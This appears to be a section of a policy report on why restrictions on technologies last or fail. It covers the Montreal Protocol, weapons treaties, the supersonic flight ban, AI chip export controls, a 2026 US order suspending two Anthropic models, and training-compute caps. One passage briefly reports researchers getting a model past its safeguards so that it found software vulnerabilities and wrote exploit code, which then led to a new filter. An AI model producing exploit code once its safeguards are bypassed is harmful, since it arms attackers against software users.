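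The surveys therefore show that people sometimes give up valuable technologies, but not how often. CNAS (2022), an American security think tank, asked the more useful question of why arms control succeeds in some cases and not in others. Formal restrictions are the best place to look for an answer because they have a text and a starting date, and researchers can usually find out who broke them.

### The Montreal Protocol

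The Montreal Protocol made an industry give up an established product, which the biologists' pauses never did. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam worldwide when scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs, and later to phase them out by 1996 in rich countries and 2010 elsewhere. Production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade, according to Dugoua (2021).

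Much of the industry eventually supported the treaty. The American company DuPont had about a quarter of the world CFC market in the late 1970s. According to the environmental news site Dialogue Earth, it identified a replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. DuPont still resisted regulation for years, since it had little reason to sell a more expensive chemical while the cheaper one was legal. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) argues that DuPont's interests changed as CFCs became less profitable and the US government threatened to regulate them at home. An international ban would force customers to buy the new chemicals, and few other companies could make them.

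Countries also had a reason to join. The treaty's trade rules, published by the Ozone Secretariat as *Article 4*, required members to stop importing the main CFCs from non-members at the start of 1990. A country that stayed out to keep making CFCs would lose most of its foreign customers. Rich members also pay into a fund that helps developing countries comply. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for the next three years, including $360 million in new money, according to the Ozone Secretariat. Every country has ratified the protocol.

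The best-known violation began around 2013, three years after the final deadline for phasing out CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Stations at remote sites around the world measure its concentration in the air, which had been falling by 0.8% a year. From 2014 it fell by only 0.5% a year, so somebody had to be releasing more. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, estimated average emissions for 2014–2016 at 67,000 tonnes a year, about 13,000 tonnes more than in 2002–2012.

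Scientists traced the CFC emissions to Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, as Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* describes. They compared measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with computer models of how the weather carries pollution. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the global increase, plus or minus 40 percentage points. After scientists published the increase in 2018, China inspected factories and announced tighter enforcement. Global emissions were back to their earlier level in 2019. *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions of CFC-12, a related gas, had also kept falling.

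The cheating went on for about five years before anyone reported it publicly, but it did little lasting damage. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra CFC-11 will delay the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally. Stephen Montzka, who led the discovery, told Science News in *A drop in CFC emissions puts the hole in the ozone layer* that "we got lucky this time" because there were stations close enough to trace most of the emissions. Large areas of Africa and South America have no stations. In November 2026, members discussed new stations but couldn't agree on how to run them or on measures against illegal trade. Two months earlier, the World Meteorological Organization had warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

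A legal exemption may do more harm than the cheating. The protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials, because its drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) projects that 3.6% will escape over the rest of the century, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery in the middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years if governments do nothing, according to IIR's *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*.

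The protocol has still worked better than almost any other treaty. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* projects that the ozone layer will recover by about 2066 over the Antarctic and 2040 over most of the world. Substitutes probably contributed the most to this success, because they let people keep their refrigerators and let the largest producer profit from the ban. The trade rules then made it costly for countries to stay out of the treaty. Monitoring became important later, once most countries had complied and a factory could save money by secretly using the old chemical again.

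### Chemical and biological weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans making, storing and using chemical weapons. Members declare their stocks and certain chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors check the declarations on site. By July 2023 the inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. Most armies gave up little of military value, since the wind can blow gas back at the side that released it and soldiers can wear protective suits.

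Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. The government gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals but hid part of its programme. Its forces later attacked towns with sarin and chlorine. Inspectors could not have removed the country's chlorine, because it has ordinary uses such as treating drinking water.

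Investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for several chemical attacks, including a sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the joint investigation later that year. In response, OPCW members gave the organisation the power to assign blame itself. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, a very mild punishment for gassing civilians. Inspectors got much better access only after rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024.

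The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. The Soviet Union, one of those five, helped negotiate the convention and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments were suspicious, especially after the anthrax escape at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but couldn't demand to see the laboratories. They learned how large the programme was only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

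The difference between the two cases isn't necessarily due to inspections. Syria would have been easier to catch under either treaty, because it used its weapons on people who filmed the results, while the Soviet Union kept its biological weapons in storage. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for, because the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines and a country that can regrow a microbe from a small sample doesn't need a large stockpile.

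Even so, visits seem to help. When American and British experts toured four Soviet sites in 1991, they found strong signs of weapons work despite their hosts' efforts to hide it. Regular inspections might not have stopped the programme but would have made it much harder to hide for most of two decades.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over an inspection system in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would not catch cheats and might expose the secrets of drug companies and of its own biological defence research. According to the defence publication War on the Rocks, monitoring AI training poses a similar problem, since each additional check may reveal something of strategic value.

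### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed all dangerous nuclear work under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. According to one of them, Soviet leaders saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

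The treaty works mainly by tracking nuclear material. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make and require large industrial plants to produce in quantity. Countries without nuclear weapons let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) audit their nuclear material. Inspectors weigh it, seal containers, install cameras and check whether anything is missing. They aim to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, before anyone could turn it into a weapon. The IAEA sets this at 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

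An audit covers only what a country has declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected facilities until the 1991 Gulf War exposed it. The IAEA then drew up an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work, but signing it is voluntary.

Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered, most of which they abandoned. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. But a country that briefly considered a programme gave up much less than South Africa, which built six bombs and took them apart. It's also hard to tell how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty contributed. South Africa joined only after it had dismantled its weapons, and Taiwan and South Korea gave up their programmes largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted.

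North Korea joined the treaty in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found a violation when their samples didn't match what the country had declared about its plutonium. Diplomats spent the next decade trying to get it to comply. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production but later collapsed, and in January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. Any member can withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. Other countries had known about the violation for 14 years but were not willing to risk a war over it.

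Test explosions are even easier to detect than missing plutonium. A global network, planned to have more than 300 stations, detects vibrations in the ground, sea and air and samples the air for radioactive particles. It picked up all six of North Korea's tests, although the first was equivalent to less than a thousand tonnes of TNT. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which set up this network, has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Even so, North Korea was the only country confirmed to have carried out a nuclear test explosion between 1999 and 2025. The large nuclear powers had already run more than 2,000 tests between them and could rely on computer simulations, so they had less to gain from further tests.

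The limits on American and Russian arsenals have fared much worse. The New START treaty, in force from 2011, allowed each country 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, after relations with the United States collapsed over the war in Ukraine. It said it would still respect the limits, but American inspectors could no longer check. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor ready.

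In September 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to New START's warhead limits for another year if the United States did the same. Either side could drop such an arrangement at any time. The treaty lapsed because the two governments no longer valued it enough to negotiate a replacement in time, not because warheads had become impossible to count. Its fixed end date meant that neither government had to take the blame for leaving.

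### Supersonic flight over land

An aircraft that flies faster than sound produces a sonic boom, which people on the ground hear as a sudden bang. In 1964 the US government flew military jets over Oklahoma City for six months to see how residents would react to about eight booms a day. By the end, roughly a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the booms. Congress stopped paying for an American supersonic airliner in 1971, and in 1973 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land without special permission.

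The ban held for 52 years with hardly any effort. An airline could not have broken it secretly, because a sonic boom can be heard for miles, and one that tried would have lost its permission to fly. Very few companies had a supersonic aircraft. The only one that carried passengers to the United States was the British-French Concorde, which crossed the Atlantic at full speed and slowed down before it reached land. No American manufacturer was losing sales, so nobody with much influence in Washington had a strong reason to fight the rule.

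That changed when American startups began developing new supersonic jets. In January 2025 one of them, Boom Supersonic, flew a test aircraft faster than sound over California without an audible boom on the ground. The aircraft flew high enough, and at a low enough supersonic speed, that the atmosphere bent the sound back upwards. In June, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the speed ban within 180 days and to develop a noise-based standard.

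The ban became partly obsolete because it restricted speed when the public's objection was to noise. In 1973 this distinction made little practical difference. Once engineers could make supersonic flight quieter, the rule prohibited some flights that would disturb nobody. The ban may also have delayed quieter designs, since a company had little reason to develop a quiet supersonic airliner that it couldn't fly across the country. AI Impacts noticed a similar effect in nuclear power, where restrictions on building plants slowed the learning that would have made them cheaper. Supersonic travel uses a great deal of fuel, so it might have remained rare even without the ban.

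Repeal was quick because the restriction was a domestic agency rule. A president could order its removal without asking another country or waiting for Congress to pass a law. A new government could remove caps on AI just as easily if they were based only on an agency's rules.

### Conditions for durability, and what AI lacks

No single condition explains why some of these restrictions lasted. The Montreal Protocol met nearly all of the conditions in the table, and New START had excellent verification for years but still expired.

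| Condition | Where it helped | Where its absence hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Few producers, or an input that is hard to make | CFCs; plutonium and enriched uranium | Biological weapons, which need mostly ordinary laboratory equipment |
| An acceptable substitute | New refrigerants; conventional weapons in place of gas | North Korea, which saw nothing else that would protect its government as well |
| Violations that outsiders can detect | CFCs in the air; nuclear tests; sonic booms | The Soviet biological weapons programme |
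| A cost for leaving or staying out | Trade rules on CFCs | North Korea's withdrawal, which other countries didn't prevent |
| Powerful parties that gain from the restriction | DuPont; the superpowers in 1968 | New START after relations collapsed |
| No expiry date | Chemical Weapons Convention | New START |
| A rule that members can adjust as technology changes | Successive cuts to CFCs | The supersonic ban, which limited speed instead of noise |

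Maas thinks AI lacks several of the features that made restraint possible in the past. Governments often dropped technologies that would have taken many years to build, might not have worked and would have earned nothing along the way. A nuclear-powered aircraft is useless until it flies, but an AI developer can sell each model on the way to a more powerful one. Projects were also easier to stop when a single institution controlled them, as DARPA did with its thinking machines. AI has many developers in several countries, so the work can continue even if one of them stops.

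His remaining reason, that the public was less averse to AI than to some earlier technologies, looks weaker than it did in 2022. The petition and the bills against superintelligence have appeared since then. Public hostility can be powerful, as the history of nuclear power shows, but AI Impacts warns that it is hard to direct. People who reject data centres because of electricity costs may not support a treaty on dangerous models.

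Maas also argues that AI has few of the features that helped countries agree on weapons bans. The works that Hatz reviewed give some of the reasons, which are that software is harder to track than uranium, private companies lead the research, and no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. Péczeli (2024) concludes that arms control can help manage competition in emerging technologies but cannot limit their development. Maas was somewhat more hopeful about military AI in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* (2019), because shared norms had helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons.

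The main exception is hardware, because very few organisations can make advanced chips and inspectors can count them, as with enriched uranium. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, objects that existing arms control was never built for this kind of competition. That is true, but CFCs were in a similar position before 1987, when no treaty had ever phased out an industrial chemical. A harder problem is telling permitted uses from forbidden ones. AI Impacts points out that neighbours can tell when someone starts building a nuclear power plant, whereas a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine.

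A treaty restricting AI may also have less room for error. Five years of cheating on CFC-11 will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by only about a year, because the harm depended on how much gas escaped. If a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, as AI Impacts thinks possible, one violation might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Even a treaty as successful as the Montreal Protocol would then be inadequate, because the Protocol relied on having time to find violators and correct the damage.

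## Export controls on AI chips and models

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted by law which AI chips companies may sell to China, without waiting for a treaty. For 18 days in June 2026, it also restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models. Isolation was a default that developers could switch off whenever they liked, whereas export controls are binding, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison. If law restrains AI companies no better than the habit of isolating AI did, these two cases should show it.

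### Why chips are a chokepoint

Few companies design advanced AI chips, and only a handful supply the machines, factories and memory that the chips require. Before the controls, Nvidia had 90% of the Chinese market for AI computing, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. US law also applies to factories abroad, so a chip made in Taiwan with American technology can need an American licence.

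China has spent more than a decade trying to make its own chips. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate subcommittee that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that manufacturers probably made around a hundred times as many. Chhabra is head of national security at Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for the controls, but he cited testimony by Commerce Department officials for these figures. Chinese firms can't legally buy ASML's most advanced machines for printing chips. Epoch AI also found that Huawei's chips tended to have many defects and were scattered among many developers, which makes a large training run harder.

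Export controls give governments control over who gets a new chip, but much less control after the sale, when the buyer can resell the chip, ship it across another border or rent it out over the internet.

### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It can change most of them without a vote in Congress, and it often has.

| Date | Change | Direction |
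|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them | Tighter |
| October 2023 | New thresholds catch chips that Nvidia had redesigned for China; Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences too | Tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule: licences for advanced chips worldwide and for the weights of some models | Tighter, on paper |
| May 2025 | BIS announces that it won't enforce the Diffusion Rule | Looser |
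| September 2025 | Affiliates Rule: restrictions extend to companies that blacklisted firms own by half or more | Tighter |
| November 2025 | BIS suspends the Affiliates Rule for a year | Looser |
| January 2026 | BIS considers sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese customers, and for shipments to five more countries | Tighter |

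The Diffusion Rule was the broadest of these measures, and most of it never took effect. Companies and allied governments protested. On 13 May 2025, two days before the rule was due to start, BIS announced plans to rescind it and told its enforcement officials to ignore it in the meantime, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. The formal rescission took another 18 months, during which exporters couldn't be sure which older requirements still applied. At the end of May 2026, BIS had to confirm that Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad still needed licences, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains.

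BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule after six weeks. The suspension followed President Trump's trade talks with Xi Jinping, in which China agreed to suspend new limits on its exports of rare earths and magnets, according to Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule One Year Effective November 10* (2025). The government gave up the restriction in exchange for a concession from another country. A legal cap on AI might be traded away in the same way, a risk that voluntary isolation never faced.

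Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security had refused such sales by default. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this policy with case-by-case review and several conditions. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and Nvidia may not send China more than half as many H200s as it sells to American customers. The chips also seem to incur a 25% tariff when they enter the United States for testing, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026).

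By 11 May 2026, BIS had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties. The two chipmakers had asked to sell more than 3.4 million, ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reported. The buyers included Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon says have ties to the Chinese military. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

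U.S. records list the approved sales of AI chips to China as "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion worth of chips under licence in a single quarter, then announced in November that it had stopped. No rule had withdrawn its permission. The company's chair said "national security dynamics" were changing its market, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). This suggests that political pressure can restrict sales that the law allows.

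The controls had also left a large gap, because a Chinese company that couldn't buy an advanced chip could still rent one abroad. The Singapore-based company Megaspeed put billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips into data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology firms, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* (2026).

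BIS restricted the renting of advanced chips to Chinese companies on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than a set threshold, equivalent to roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, unless the buyer has an American parent company. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show who is renting it, so enforcement will depend heavily on what operators know about their customers and are willing to report.

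The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, although BIS normally drafts chip rules and asks other departments for comments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had pressed Commerce for months to act on Megaspeed.

### How many chips reached China anyway

There are no public records of how many chips are smuggled, so researchers start from the cases that investigators or reporters have uncovered and estimate how many others went unnoticed. CNAS (2025) used a probabilistic model of this kind to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips supplied about 10% of the computing power for AI training that China acquired that year, with a range of 1% to 40%.

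Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated total smuggling through 2025 in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Indictments and press investigations pointed to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing. After allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI gave a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million and a median of 660,000, which would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The bottom of the range is close to the documented total, so most of the uncertainty is about undetected smuggling.

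Both estimates are uncertain because no one knows what fraction of smugglers get caught. Trade statistics offer a partial check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Bookkeeping differences are unlikely to explain a gap of over $3 billion, though two countries' trade figures seldom match exactly.

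Enforcement has been patchy. S&P Global (2026) reported that, as of July 2026, BIS had added no names to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. The agency was then asking Congress for $301 million for enforcement, up from $122 million.

### How far the controls slowed Chinese developers

China probably has much less computing power because of the controls. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's leading AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which would raise the share to 7 or 8% if they make up a third of China's total.

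ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a somewhat higher total than Epoch AI's figures imply. One analyst counted chips, including smuggled ones, and added an estimate for rented Western capacity, for a total of about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that number worked backwards from the computing that China's AI industry seemed to need and got 2.8 million. The agreement adds only limited confidence because, as the colleague acknowledges, the second method involved a lot of guesswork.

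The effect on Chinese models is much harder to judge. Chhabra testified that the controls had "meaningfully constrained" Chinese AI, and pointed to a 2025 speech in which Xi conceded that China was short of key technologies. But the best Chinese open-weight models trail the public frontier by months, a far smaller gap than in hardware.

There are several possible reasons. Chinese developers have trained models on answers from American models, a technique called distillation, and they have rented chips abroad. A developer also doesn't need a large share of the world's chips to train one good model. A chip shortage may hurt a developer more when it wants to run many experiments or serve many customers, which benchmarks don't measure.

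Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, and the lag might have disappeared. But four years of controls on the industry's best chokepoint have not kept Chinese developers even a year behind on most public measures, which should temper hopes of stopping dangerous capabilities from spreading by restricting chips.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

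David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the White House had first asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei to voluntarily fix or withdraw Fable 5, and that Amodei had declined, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Permanent residents didn't count as foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the order a misunderstanding, but the company switched off both models for everyone that night.

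Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order had taken effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Businesses had also built the models into their software, so a request from an American company might come from an employee in Toronto or from an automated program working for that employee. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned customers that they too might have to control such indirect use. Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) noted that a complete shutdown might also have served a political purpose. Perhaps it did, but it's hard to see how any company could have checked the citizenship of hundreds of millions of users in one evening.

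#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies a particular company that it needs a licence. The department relied on a regulation aimed at military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, and on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found no precedent for using these grounds to require a licence for every foreigner in the world.

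A more basic problem was whether Anthropic had exported anything. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable 5 receives only its answers, while the weights stay on a server. BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the agency power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the agency already had it.

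The government could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training on enough of its answers, so giving access amounts to handing over the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner as a deemed export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. The controls ended a week later.

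It is also doubtful that the order made anyone safer. Anthropic reported that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Kessler told a House committee that the government had assessed the risk itself. He also said that no other department had reviewed the letter, because none was required to.

Critics found the policy incoherent. Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy for the Trump administration, pointed out that the administration wanted to sell advanced chips to China while barring British users from the best American models (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

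#### How the order ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees that day. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

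Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company made four commitments to the government:

- early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so officials can test both before release
- quick reports of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
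- staff and computing power for joint research
- work with the government and competitors on a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

The law doesn't require Anthropic to keep these promises, although breaking them would now be risky. Kessler told the House committee that companies knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process for sharing new models with the government.

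### Did law fare any better than habit?

If binding restrictions end the way isolation did, companies will probably evade them whenever enough money is at stake. If legal force changes how companies behave, they will probably comply for the most part, and the restrictions are likely to fail for other reasons, such as a government repealing them, granting exemptions or failing to stop smugglers.

| Restriction | Who could lift or refuse it | What the restricted party did | How it weakened or ended |
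|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation of released models | The developer | Never adopted it | – |
| White House request about Fable 5 | Anthropic | Declined, according to Sacks | Commerce issued an order |
| Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | Complied within hours | Exemptions, then withdrawal after 18 days |
| Chip controls on American sellers | Commerce Department and the president | Applied for licences, redesigned chips and lobbied | Permission to sell H200s |
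| Chip controls on Chinese buyers | Commerce Department and the president | Some bought smuggled chips; others rented abroad | Smuggling, and rentals until November 2026 |

The June order fits the second prediction very well. If Sacks's account is right, Anthropic refused a request about a model and then obeyed an order about it within days, although it thought the order was wrong and had a respectable legal argument against it. The force of law almost certainly made the difference. Money can't explain the change, since shutting down both models cost Anthropic more than fixing or withdrawing one would have.

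Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, DW reported. This restriction is harder to classify, because no law required it but OpenAI had just seen what happened to a competitor that refused. Companies may keep a voluntary restriction in place longer if they know the government could replace it with a binding one.

The chip controls fit both predictions, depending on whose behaviour one considers. Nvidia appears to have followed the letter of the rules while designing chips to fall just below their thresholds, although California's attorney general is now investigating whether its advanced chips reached China. Middlemen in Asia evaded the rules on a large scale. They were further from American prosecutors and often had no other business in the United States to lose. Much of the remaining weakening came from the US government, which abandoned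 the Diffusion Rule, suspended the Affiliates Rule and issued licences for the H200 chip.

These two episodes can't support much of a general theory. The June order lasted 18 days, too short for anyone to organise serious evasion. Anthropic also had unusually strong reasons to comply, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Any customer could see that the models were off, whereas compliance with a secret limit on training runs would be much harder to check.

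Anthropic could obey so quickly because it ran the models on servers it controlled or rented from large cloud companies. A developer could not have recalled an open-weight model. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher whom Kahn quotes, noted that American attempts in the 1990s to restrict exports of encryption software had generally failed.

Both cases also come from one country and one body of law, which mainly restricts foreigners. American politicians can support chip controls as a way to hold back China. A cap or a pause would restrict American developers, who employ people and pay lobbyists in the United States, so the pressure to repeal it would probably be stronger.

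### Local votes on data centres

In local votes in November 2026, voters in many American communities chose to limit the building of data centres, another physical input to AI.

A local ban on construction is binding and easy to verify, because neighbours notice when a large data centre is being built. But it applies only within the town. A company that loses a vote can look for land in the next county or another country, so it loses time and money but can usually still achieve most of what the project was for. A state legislature may also be able to overrule its towns. The computing power of newly sold AI chips doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Scattered towns can't do much about that growth, but several large states acting together might.

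Many opponents of data centres object to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution, and aren't trying to limit dangerous AI. A developer could meet those objections by paying for its own clean power and using less water, and then train any model it liked.

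## Caps on training compute and on measured capability

A cap on training compute limits how much computation a developer may use to train one model. Unlike a local ban on data centres, it leaves the chips where they are.

Developers can estimate training compute before they start by calculating roughly 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under a threshold of 10^25.

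Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues list for it.

The formula covers only the main training run. Anyone writing a rule also has to decide whether to count later training, failed experiments, and the compute another model used to produce the training text.

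### Reporting thresholds and ceilings

Two existing laws use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, but neither caps it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce its risks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and requires the largest developers above it to publish how they manage catastrophic risks.

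A ceiling would make training runs above it illegal, so mistakes in setting it would matter more than mistakes in setting a reporting threshold. If a reporting threshold is too low, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. A ceiling that is too low blocks useful research, and one that is too high doesn't prevent the danger.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Compute is a cruder measure, but regulators can check it in advance.

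### The draft agreement on superintelligence

The international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 caps training at 10^24 FLOP, with a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of a finished model. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and nobody can withdraw the ones with open weights. Under the agreement, people could keep using those models but couldn't legally make large improvements to them.

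For a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data and use only techniques from an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. The two rivals would therefore have to make a large concession, letting China block a medium-sized training run in California and the United States block one in Hangzhou.

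Within 120 days, members would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few hobbyists. A cluster of that size would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP of training and two years to reach 10^24. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement.

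The most contentious part is a ban on research into making general-purpose models much more capable or cheaper to train, spreading training over many sites, and designing better AI chips. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they think limits on compute would fail without the ban.

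One reason is that training methods steadily improve, so ordinary consumer computers might eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of progress at the usual rate. A completely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips from the start.

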